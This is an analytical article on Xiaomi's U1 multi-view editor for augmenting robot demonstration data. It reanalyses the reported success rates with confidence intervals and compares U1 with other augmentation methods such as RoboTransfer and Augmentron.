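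A policy with this much general training needs relatively few demonstrations of a new task. Xiaomi trained the policy on four difficult tasks, using an average of less than 10 hours of demonstrations per task, and it succeeded in 75% of attempts. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 40%.

### Five tasks, with and without edits

In the U1 test, the robot had to put books on a shelf, pack a phone in its box, put away seasoning bottles, bag fruit and put earbuds in their charging case. Xiaomi recorded one to eight hours of real demonstrations for each task. It then compared training on these recordings alone with training on them plus U1's edited copies. The edits changed only the tablecloths, lighting and clutter, so the original action labels still applied.

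快科技 and 凤凰网科技 give these results:

| Measure | Real demonstrations only | Real and edited |
|---|---|---|
| Success in unseen settings, all five tasks | 11.1% | 82.2% |
| Progress in unseen settings, all five tasks | 48.3% | 93.6% |
| Success in unseen settings, seasoning bottles | 0% | 88.9% |
| Success in unseen settings, bagging fruit | 0% | 88.9% |
| Success in familiar settings, all five tasks | 66.7% | 86.7% |

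When the robot moved from familiar to unseen settings, success fell by 56 percentage points if the policy was trained without edited data, but by only 4 if it was trained with it. The policy trained without edited data could do two thirds of the jobs at the original table, so it had learned the movements but could not use them reliably when the scene looked different.

In familiar settings, the first policy scored 66.7%, not far below the 75% that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 achieved on other tasks with a similar amount of data. This helps to rule out the possibility that Xiaomi trained the first policy badly, in which case almost any change would have looked like a large improvement.

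The first policy's poor performance in new settings is still surprising, because Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had trained on recordings from many places. Xiaomi reports that after this general training, the model can do various jobs in unseen environments without further demonstrations. The final training on a few hours of similar recordings may have undone some of this through catastrophic forgetting, which the U0 team also tried to prevent. Mixing some of the earlier, more varied robot recordings into the last stage might have prevented part of the drop without editing any demonstrations.

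The accounts give separate results for only two tasks, but the averages reveal something about the other three. If all five tasks count equally, the average success on books, phones and earbuds in unseen settings was

$$\frac{5\times 11.1-2\times 0}{3}\approx 18.5\%$$

without edited data, and by the same calculation 77.8% with it. The two tasks with the least data therefore did better than the rest once Xiaomi added the edits. A likely reason is that they are easier. A bottle or an apple can land a centimetre off without consequences, while an earbud has to fit into a hollow of its own shape, and Xiaomi probably recorded more hours for the tasks that needed them. One hour of recordings was enough for bagging fruit, but it may not be for a task that requires more precision.

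### Why progress can be high when success is low

In unseen settings, the policy without edited data got almost halfway through its tasks on average, yet it finished only one in nine. The report on U1's predecessor, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, explains how Xiaomi measured progress for that model, and it probably used the same method for U1. The team divides each task into $K$ milestones in a fixed order. If the robot completes the first $\ell$ of them, its progress is

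$$\frac{\ell}{K}$$

and the attempt is a success only if $\ell=K$. Storing a pair of earphones had eight milestones, from grasping the case to closing the lid and setting the case down. A robot that does everything except the last step gets 88% for progress and nothing for success.

Small errors add up over a long task. Suppose the robot completes each milestone with probability $q$, provided it has completed the ones before. Then

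$$\text{success}=q^{K},\qquad \text{average progress}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q^{k}$$

With eight milestones and $q=0.90$, the robot succeeds 43% of the time and its average progress is 64%. Raising $q$ to 0.98 about doubles the success rate, to 85%, and increases average progress to 91%. A policy that becomes a little more reliable at each milestone can therefore finish the task far more often.

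The two measures together also show roughly how far the failed attempts got. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failures without edited data had an average progress of

$$\frac{0.483-0.111}{1-0.111}\approx 42\%$$

The same calculation gives 64% for the failures with edited data. So even with a new tablecloth, the first policy usually completed several steps before failing. The second policy failed much less often, and its failures tended to come later.

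When bagging fruit, a policy could also fail by picking the wrong objects. The policy that also bagged binder clips and a power bank moved well enough to pick them up. If Xiaomi counted every such attempt as a failure, which seems reasonable, a policy could bag every apple and still have a success rate of 0%. 快科技 and 凤凰网科技 don't give the scoring rule, so the 0% doesn't show how much of the problem was poor movement and how much was picking the wrong objects.

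### How many attempts lie behind the percentages

According to 快科技, the experiment consisted of 120 trials on the real robot. The accounts don't give the number for each task, but it can be inferred from the percentages. If Xiaomi divided the trials equally among five tasks and two ways of training, each combination would have had 12. With at most 12 trials, the only fraction that rounds to 88.9% is 8 out of 9, which would leave three of the 12 for the familiar settings.

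The other results fit this division. Over five tasks, each way of training would have 45 trials in unseen settings and 15 in familiar ones. The results would then be 5 out of 45 (11.1%), 37 out of 45 (82.2%), 10 out of 15 (66.7%) and 13 out of 15 (86.7%). Four matches to the decimal are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the counts below are inferred, and Xiaomi's announcement does not confirm them.

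With so few trials, the observed percentage can be quite far from the rate the robot would reach over thousands of attempts. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the plausible range. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it runs between the two values of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z=1.96$ gives 95% confidence.

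| Result | Inferred count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, real only | 5 of 45 | 11.1% | 5% to 23% |
| Unseen, real and edited | 37 of 45 | 82.2% | 69% to 91% |
| One one-hour task, unseen, real only | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0% to 30% |
| One one-hour task, unseen, real and edited | 8 of 9 | 88.9% | 57% to 98% |
| Familiar, real only | 10 of 15 | 66.7% | 42% to 85% |
| Familiar, real and edited | 13 of 15 | 86.7% | 62% to 96% |

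The evidence for the main result is strong. The intervals for 11.1% and 82.2% are far apart, and a related calculation puts the true gain between 53 and 82 percentage points. Even for a single one-hour task, two equally good policies would produce a split as extreme as 0 against 8 out of 9 only about once in 2,400 experiments. But the 88.9% is a rough figure. With only nine trials, the robot's true success rate at bagging fruit could plausibly be anywhere from 57%, which would be of little use in a shop, to 98%, which might make it worth buying.

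The improvement in familiar settings, three more successes in 15 trials, could easily be due to chance. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about 39% of such experiments.

These intervals assume that the trials are independent, which may not be true. In its test of U0, Xiaomi ran three trials with each arrangement of the objects. If it did the same here, a robot that failed once because of a particular lamp would probably fail the next two times. In the extreme case, where the three trials always end the same way, 45 trials provide only as much information as 15 independent ones. The intervals for the main result would then widen to 3% to 35% without edited data and 57% to 94% with it, but they still wouldn't overlap.

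The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. A policy retrained on the same examples in a different order can perform somewhat better or worse. If Xiaomi trained each policy once, this variation could explain a few points of the difference, but hardly 71 points.

### A smaller gain in simulation

Xiaomi seems to have run a second test in simulation, with much less impressive results. According to Le Fil Robotique's AI-written summary of Xiaomi's report, success outside the training conditions rose from 4.4% to 16.3%. None of the other accounts includes this result, and the summary doesn't name the benchmark, so these figures are less certain than those for the real robot.

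If the figures are correct, success nearly quadrupled in simulation but rose more than sevenfold on the real robot. The simulated robot still succeeded only 16.3% of the time. One possible reason is that the simulated tasks were harder. 辛 reports that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 took first place on RoboDojo, a simulation benchmark, with a success rate of only 13.93%, up from the previous best of 8.80%. On another benchmark, RoboCasa365, the same policy succeeded 57.6% of the time, according to Xiaomi. A success rate of 16.3% could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the benchmark.

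Editing can't teach new movements, so the most useful missing number is the policy's success rate in familiar simulated scenes. If that rate was 20%, the edits recovered three quarters of the drop in new scenes by raising success there from 4.4% to 16.3%, but only about a fifth if it was 60%.

The benchmark may also have changed more than the appearance of the scene. Some simulated tests move the objects, tilt the camera or swap one cup for another of a different shape. Training on demonstrations edited to show new tablecloths wouldn't prepare a robot for any of these changes. In the real test, the changes that 快科技 describes were the same kinds that U1 had made in its edits.

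U1 might edit simulated images less well than photographs because the two look different. This explanation is weaker if Xiaomi trained U1 on the same images as U0, because those included many simulated scenes.

Harder tasks and changes beyond appearance are probably the main reasons. Both would mean the real test suited the method unusually well. If another group designed the benchmark, the simulation would also have an advantage over the real test, because its designers chose the changes without knowing what U1 can edit.

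### The earlier test with U0

Xiaomi had already run a similar experiment in July 2026, with altered images from U0 and with π0.5 as the policy. The three tasks were storing earphones, folding a towel and packing four objects into a box. For each task, the team recorded about 40 hours of real demonstrations and made about 40 hours of altered ones. It trained one policy on only the real recordings and another on both, keeping all other training settings the same.

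The team then tested the robot under two sets of conditions. In the familiar set, it changed only the positions of the objects. In the unfamiliar set, the team also used tablecloths not seen in the demonstrations, often with complicated patterns or shiny surfaces, and lit the table with dim lamps, coloured lamps or a disco ball. Each policy attempted every task nine times in each set, for a total of 108 attempts.

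The U0 report's summary describes the result as a rise in success rate from 36.9% to 63.2%, but the report's section on the experiment lists progress as the only measure. 辛's article on the release of U0 also describes the gain as one in progress. The figures should therefore be compared with U1's progress of 48.3% and 93.6%, not its success rates.

| | U0 test | U1 test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
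| Tasks | 3 | 5 |
| Real demonstrations per task | About 40 hours | 1 to 8 hours |
| Unseen trials per policy | 27 | 45 (inferred) |
| Unseen progress, real only | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| Unseen progress, real and edited | 63.2% | 93.6% |
| Gain | 26.3 points | 45.3 points |
| Familiar settings | About the same, slightly worse on some tasks | Success up from 66.7% to 86.7% |

U0's gain is less certain than U1's. A standard deviation of 35 points in the progress of individual attempts is plausible for scores that range from 0% to 100%. If that is the value, the 95% margin on the difference is about 19 points, and the true gain could be anywhere from 7 to 45 points.

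The two experiments can't show whether U1's direct edits are better for training robots than U0's depth maps, because they also differed in policy, task and lighting. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 adapts to new tasks better than π0.5 does, folding a towel is harder than bagging fruit, and a disco ball is a harsher test than a coloured lamp. A fair comparison would require editing the same recordings with both models and training the same policy on each set.

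The U0 test shows that more recordings from the same place don't solve the problem. The policy trained without altered data had 40 hours of recordings per task, many times what some of the U1 tasks had, but it still got little more than a third of the way through its tasks in unseen conditions.

In familiar settings, U0's altered recordings brought no benefit and perhaps a small loss. The team thinks this is because the policy had to use some of its capacity on images that contained nothing new about those settings. Success in familiar settings was higher with U1's edits, though the intervals above suggest this may be chance. The difference between U0 and U1 could also be real. A policy trained on only an hour of recordings can memorise accidental details, such as a crease in the cloth, and edited copies make this harder. Memorising is less of a danger with 40 hours of recordings.

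The U0 team also describes how its robots failed. Some tried to pick up a spot of light that the disco ball had thrown on the table. Others lost sight of a towel's edge against a cloth of similar colour, unfolded a towel they had already folded, or held an earphone case the wrong way round. Policies trained with and without altered data both made such mistakes, but the one trained with it corrected itself more often, while the other tended to get stuck. Depth maps lose small markings, which could explain why robots confused the two sides of the case, but the policy trained without altered data sometimes did so too.

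### Which comparisons are missing

快科技, 凤凰网科技, Goodtech and 杨 describe a comparison between training with and without U1's edits. TechNode traces the figures to Xiaomi's project repository. None of the five mentions another comparison, so several questions remain about what caused the gain.

It is unclear whether both policies trained for equally long. Suppose Xiaomi added four edited hours to each real hour and had both policies go through their data the same number of times. The policy with edited data would then get five times as many updates to its parameters. The extra updates might improve its grip or make its movements smoother, which would explain part of the improvement in familiar environments. They are a poor explanation for the gain in unseen environments, because extra training on a single tablecloth would, if anything, make the policy depend on that tablecloth more. The U0 team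 avoided this problem by keeping the training settings identical.

A more serious alternative to U1's editing is to shift the colours and brightness of every image at random during training, which takes almost no computing time and leaves all objects where they were. A policy trained this way might cope with a blue lamp or a red tablecloth about as well as one trained on U1's edits. It would not learn to leave a power bank on the table, since recolouring never adds one to the picture. Training a third policy on recoloured copies would show how much of the 71-point gain came from new colours and how much from new objects and patterns. If recolouring alone raised success to 60%, few companies would pay for hundreds of hours of chip time to get the rest.

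Xiaomi could also have tested whether it matters that the three views match, by having U1 edit each view separately and training another policy on the result. The head camera might then show a blue cloth and the wrist cameras a green one. Mismatched task objects would probably do more harm, but a policy might learn to ignore the cloth just as well from mismatched images. If so, an ordinary editor that handles one picture at a time would be good enough for tablecloths, and U1's main technical advance would matter less for this purpose.

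The "unseen" test settings were absent from the real demonstrations, but the edited ones may have included very similar settings. If the engineers already had the test tablecloths when they wrote their editing instructions, they could have unintentionally asked U1 for the same patterns, and the policy would then have trained on images that closely resembled the test settings. A second group could prevent this by choosing the tablecloths, lamps and clutter after the editing is finished.

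Even with a careful choice of cloths, the edits and the test covered the same three kinds of change: new cloths, lights and clutter. Xiaomi knew in advance that the robot would face these and prepared it for them. A company that installs a robot in a customer's kitchen will also run into changes it did not expect, such as a glossy worktop that reflects the arms or moving shadows from a window. Testing the policy on a kind of change that the edits left out would show whether it learned to ignore irrelevant details in general or only the ones U1 had varied.

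For a company deciding whether to use U1, the most relevant alternative may be to record the same demonstrations with more variety. An operator with one hour could record ten minutes at each of six tables, or change the cloth and scatter some office supplies every ten minutes, which would add a few minutes of work. The images would have perfect geometry, and all three views would agree. Six real settings offer far less variety than thousands of edited ones, but the CALVIN results for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 suggest that a policy trained in only three simulated environments can do nearly as well in a fourth. If six tablecloths raised the success rate from 11% to 70%, the company would have to decide whether the remaining 12 points justified the cost of U1.

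## Other ways to vary robot training data

U1 learned from examples how three camera views fit together. Other research groups rely more on measured geometry, such as depth maps, camera positions or a 3D simulation. Some have trained robots on the resulting data and made comparisons that are missing from the accounts of Xiaomi's test.

### Repainting recorded video

*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier repainting systems, both from 2023. ROSIE used an image generator to fill in parts of robot recordings, and GenAug put demonstrated behaviour into new visual settings. ROSIE edited each frame separately, so a new tablecloth could change from one frame to the next.

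Later systems generate whole video clips. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer uses a recording's depth maps and object outlines to produce a realistic video with the same layout. According to *RoboTransfer* (2025), which presents a competing system, Cosmos-Transfer works well for a fixed camera, but its quality drops notably for moving wrist cameras.

RoboTransfer generates the videos from an overhead camera and two wrist cameras side by side as one wide video, so it can use information from each view when generating the others. Its inputs are depth maps, maps of the direction each surface faces, a picture of the new background and pictures of the objects.

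The quality of these inputs affects how well the views match. The team counted the points that a matching program found in both the left wrist view and the overhead view. The program found 143 with noisy raw readings from the depth sensors and 150 with depth maps estimated by an AI model. Putting all the cameras' depth maps on the same scale raised the count to 183, and adding the surface directions raised it to 202.

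The team tested the edited videos on a two-armed robot that had to pick up a spoon, put it on a tray, pick it up again with the other hand and put it in a cup. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 80.0% of the time in the original setting, but only 13.3% with new objects and a new background. Further training with edited videos raised success in the new setting to 46.7%, which recovers half of the drop. The paper doesn't state the number of trials. The improved policy had 50,000 more training steps than the original, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

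*RoboTransfer* changes only how things look, and its depth maps make it hard to add or remove an object, as they did for U0. *EMMA* (2025), which describes another video editor for robot recordings, also reports that depth estimates are inaccurate for tiny objects in cluttered scenes and that these errors harm the policy. An earbud would be difficult for both systems.

### New surfaces compared with plain noise

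Augmentron, which draws a new scene once per recording and pastes the original robot and task objects on top, had a larger robot test. The team, mostly from the American data company Scale AI, used π0.5 as the policy and gave it one fixed view and two wrist views, much like Xiaomi's setup. The three tasks were putting a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. The real data were 1,793 demonstrations, or about nine hours.

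Each result below covers 150 trials, 50 per task. The robot worked in the original setting, then with unfamiliar objects lying around, then on reflective steel instead of wood.

| Training data | Training steps | Original setting | With clutter | On steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30,000 | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half real, half edited | 30,000 | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| One third real, two thirds edited | 30,000 | 68.0% | 50.7% | 58.7% |
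| One third real, two thirds edited | 45,000 | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Half real, half edited by RoboEngine | 45,000 | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Half real, half with noise | 45,000 | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the policies had the same amount of data and the same training. Replacing half the real recordings with edited ones raised success with clutter by 27 points (95% margin of about ±10 points). The gain on steel came mostly from towel folding, where success rose by 40 points, compared with 2 on the cup task and 8 on the vase task. The team trained only one policy per task and recipe, so some of these differences may be due to luck in training.

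*Augmentron* describes edits to the surroundings and the work surface but no added clutter, yet the policy trained on the edited data still coped much better with clutter. A policy can therefore learn to ignore a kind of change that the edits did not include. This makes it more plausible that U1's edits would also help in a kitchen with changes that Xiaomi's engineers did not prepare for.

The last row matters most for U1. For this policy, the team left the robot and the task objects intact and corrupted the rest of each image, which takes almost no computing power and produces images that don't look like any real room. The policy still succeeded in 52.0% of the trials with clutter, compared with 18.0% for the policy trained only on real images. The comparison is rough because the policy trained on corrupted images also had more data and more training steps, but crude noise may provide much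 of the benefit of a sophisticated editor.

RoboEngine cuts out the robot and generates a new background for each image. It did about as well as noise in the setting with clutter. In the other two settings, it did worse than both noise and the policy trained only on real data.

With clutter on the table, the policy trained with noise folded the towel in 88% of trials, slightly more than the 80% for the best Augmentron policy. But on the most precise task, putting the flower in the vase, it succeeded in only 6% of trials, compared with 44% for the best Augmentron policy. If the same applies to Xiaomi's tasks, a simple method like adding noise might be enough for bagging fruit but not for putting earbuds in their case.

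When the team raised the share of edited data from half to two thirds, success rose in the cluttered setting but fell in the other two. *RoboTransfer* also reports its best result with half edited data, although training only on edited videos gave 40.0% success. The accounts of U1 don't give the proportion of edited data Xiaomi used.

Drawing the scene only once also saves a lot of time. On eight Nvidia H100 chips, Augmentron took 28 minutes to edit half an hour of recordings from four cameras. RoboEngine took more than 8 hours, and Cosmos-Transfer took more than 10 for just one camera. U1 would need about 8 hours on eight H20 chips to edit half an hour of recordings from three cameras, sampled ten times a second. U1 takes longer than Augmentron mainly because it redraws every image, though the H20 is also a slower chip.

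### When the views need to match

Editing each camera view independently would be simpler than what U1 does, and Jiang and colleagues tested whether it is good enough. They replayed demonstrations in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and rendered the views from an outside camera and a wrist camera separately. In some training sets, both views had the same new textures and lighting. In others, the program chose a new look for each view independently. Each camera showed the same range of appearances in both kinds of set, so the only difference was whether the two views matched. The policies trained on the original and four altered copies of each demonstration.

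Across seven tasks in scenes with unfamiliar textures, policies succeeded 82.9% of the time when trained on matching views, 83.5% when trained on mismatched views, and 72.6% when trained without altered copies. Using matching rather than mismatched views changed the success rate by an estimated average of −0.6 percentage points (90% interval −3.4 to 2.1), so the mismatch did no measurable harm. The team also found no clear harm when the object to be grasped had a different colour in each view, or when a piece of clutter appeared in only one.

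Mismatched positions did lower success. The team moved the image of the target object by 10 centimetres in both views but left the real object and the recorded movements unchanged. Success was 3.3 points lower when the two views showed shifts in different directions than when they showed the same shift. The wrist view was especially important, as success fell by 33 points when policies that had never trained on such shifts were tested with one in that view.

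These results suggest that an ordinary editor working on one view at a time might be good enough for new tablecloths, provided it doesn't move the arms or the task objects. For training a robot, U1's ability to keep an apple in the same place across three views is much more important than its ability to match the checks on a cloth, which may add little.

The study used small policies that learned from low-resolution images without general training, so Xiaomi-Robotics-1 may react differently. A second type of policy, which combines the views more like many vision-language-action models do, lost an estimated 2.2 points when object colours differed between views. This loss could be due to chance, because the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 5.3.

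New appearances helped on average, but their effect varied widely between tasks. They raised success by 48 points when the robot had to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, but lowered it by 11 points when it had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. Xiaomi's five-task average could hide similar differences.

### Building geometry into the generator

Another approach is to train a model to generate the shape of a scene along with its appearance. *GeoMVGen* (Jia, Wu and Bai, 2026) does this with pointmaps, which store the 3D position of whatever each pixel shows. The model takes a colour image and a pointmap from each of two cameras, an instruction and, optionally, the robot's planned movements and the cameras' positions. It then generates a video of what happens next in both views, with matching pointmaps.

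Suppose pixel $u$ in the first view and pixel $q$ in the second show the same spot on an apple. The two predicted positions, $\hat P_1(u)$ and $\hat P_2(q)$, should then be identical. During training, the program adds a penalty that grows with

$$\frac{\left\lVert \hat P_1(u)-\hat P_2(q)\right\rVert}{s}$$

where $s$ is a fixed number that reflects the size of the scene. To find out which pixels belong together, the program needs the true shape of the scene and the exact camera positions. The finished model no longer needs these pairs, but it still needs pointmaps of the starting scene.

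In simulation, the shapes in the two views were 13 millimetres apart on average, compared with 29 for an earlier system called 4DGen. The penalty for disagreement between views may have contributed little to this, since in short training runs on one task the distance was 15.9 millimetres with such penalties and 16.3 without any. A penalty encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee it, so this model, like U1, has to learn to keep the views consistent, though probably from more precise information than U1 had.

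Jia and colleagues did not train a robot on their videos. The gripper in the videos was on average about 30 pixels from its correct position, an error less than 1% smaller than 4DGen's. If someone used such a video as a demonstration, the planned movements would serve as the action labels, and a misplaced gripper would make those labels wrong.

The model also has a different purpose from U1, because it continues a scene rather than changing it. U1 can generate a starting scene but no movements. A model like GeoMVGen could then show how a planned movement would play out from that scene, if another program supplied the missing pointmaps.

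Models that take camera positions as input can also show a scene from an angle that nobody filmed. U1's five edits do not include this. Extra angles can be useful even if the robot's own camera never moves. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026) reports that adding views from 10 degrees to either side raised a large policy's success by 8.3 points on tasks it had trained on and by 7.3 points on new ones.

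### Simulating the scene before drawing it

None of the image editors can predict what happens when a changed object behaves differently. If U1 turns an apple into a sponge of the same width, the recorded gripper stops at the sponge's surface, while a real sponge would need a tighter grip. *Rehearse in 3D, Render in 2D* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RehearsalWorld, a system that calculates the motion and then draws it.

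It starts with one image that includes depth, the camera's position and lens data, and the robot's movements. An existing model, PointWorld, turns the scene into points in space and predicts how each will move. These predictions can let an object stretch or slip out of the hand, so RehearsalWorld corrects them. When the gripper closes on an object at time $t_c$, the program stores the position of each contact point relative to the hand:

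$$r = T_{\text{hand}}(t_c)^{-1}\,p(t_c)$$

Here $p$ is the point's position in the room and $T_{\text{hand}}$ is again the position and orientation of the hand. As long as the grip lasts, the program steers the point towards

$$p(t)=T_{\text{hand}}(t)\,r$$

so the object moves with the hand. Other rules keep rigid objects in shape, limit how far cloth can stretch and account for gravity. The program then makes a rough rendering of the moving points, and a video generator turns it into realistic images.

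Engineers can change an object's material and repeat the same movement. In the team's examples, an object behaved differently as a rigid body, as jelly and as cloth. If a grape replaced an apple, a good simulation could show the gripper closing without touching the grape. Engineers would then know that the old movement no longer works, but they would still need to find a new one.

On 1,200 real recordings, the corrections reduced the error in a grasped rigid object's position relative to the gripper from 76 to 12 millimetres. Fifty people who rated videos of 300 scenes scored the contact between gripper and object 4.22 out of 5 with the corrections and 3.88 without them. They rated visual naturalness about the same in both cases.

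Still, moving points on rigid objects were on average 48 millimetres from their true positions, and each video lasts only about four seconds. The tests mostly involved grasping, and the team showed changes of material only as examples, without measuring whether real jelly or cloth would move that way. The approach could solve a problem that U1 cannot, but Liu and colleagues report no test in which a robot learned from the videos, so there is no evidence yet that it makes robots more successful.

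### What explicit geometry costs

U1 is the easiest of these systems to use on an old recording because it needs only the images and an instruction, while the others need information that many recordings lack.

| System | Needed besides colour images | What makes the views agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | An instruction | What it learned in training | May shift or reshape any object |
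| *RoboTransfer* | Depth maps, surface directions and reference pictures | Shared geometry and joint generation | Struggles to add or remove objects |
| *Augmentron* | Camera positions, robot movements and a 3D model of the robot | One new scene rendered for every camera | Adds no solid objects to the table and keeps the old lighting on the robot |
| Jia and colleagues | Starting pointmaps, and true geometry for training | Joint generation and training penalties | Places the gripper imprecisely |
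| Liu and colleagues | A depth image, camera data and robot movements | One simulated scene | Only approximates the physics |

Explicit geometry is only as accurate as its measurements. If the recorded angle of a head camera is wrong by one degree, a new tablecloth 80 centimetres away shifts by 1.4 centimetres, or about 7 pixels with the example camera used earlier. In a system like Augmentron, this error moves only the cloth, because the apple and the gripper keep their original pixels, whereas an error of the same size in U1 may move the apple.

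Explicit geometry therefore looks like the safer choice for adding new tablecloths under ordinary light when the camera positions are known. U1 has the advantage when an edit changes the lighting or adds a solid object. Augmentron projects its new surface onto a flat table, so a power bank added this way would look flat from a wrist camera, while U1 can at least try to draw its sides.

Engineers could combine the two methods by editing each view with U1 and then pasting the original robot and task objects back in. This would work only for edits that leave the lighting unchanged, and the program would still have to find the objects' outlines.

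### Is U1 the first of its kind?

杨 reports that Xiaomi calls U1 the first general model for generating and editing multiple views in robotics. Le Fil Robotique's AI-written summary gives a narrower version of the claim, that U1 is the first general editor for robots to cover all five kinds of edit.

Earlier systems also edited several robot views together. In 2025, ERMV edited recordings from several cameras, and *RoboTransfer* changed backgrounds and objects in the same arrangement of three views that U1 uses. *RoboTransfer* claimed to be the first framework to combine geometry across views with control over backgrounds and objects. According to the Hugging Face page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, Xiaomi described U0 in July 2026 as the first model to generate high-quality multi-view scenes for several types of robot.

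General editing from a written instruction is not new outside robotics. *Omni-3DEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds, removes and restyles objects across several photographs of a scene. It estimates where each photograph was taken, uses an ordinary image editor to change one, and then carries the change over to the others in about two minutes.

The team needed before-and-after pictures to train its model. Xiaomi must also have needed them if it taught U1 to edit from examples. For removals, the team used an image editor to delete an object from every view and another model to even out the differences between views. For additions, it swapped the before and after pictures, so the real photographs became the images the model had to produce. The training data had no examples of moving an object, which is one of the edits U1 offers.

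U1's combination of abilities seems to be new. A single model edits a head view and two wrist views according to one sentence, covers all five operations, and can also generate the three views from a robot state. None of the earlier systems described here does all of this. The claim that U1 is first is therefore reasonable if "general" means this full range, but not if it means only multi-view editing for robots.

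Moving objects on request is the clearest addition to what the earlier systems could do, but Xiaomi's robot test did not depend on it.
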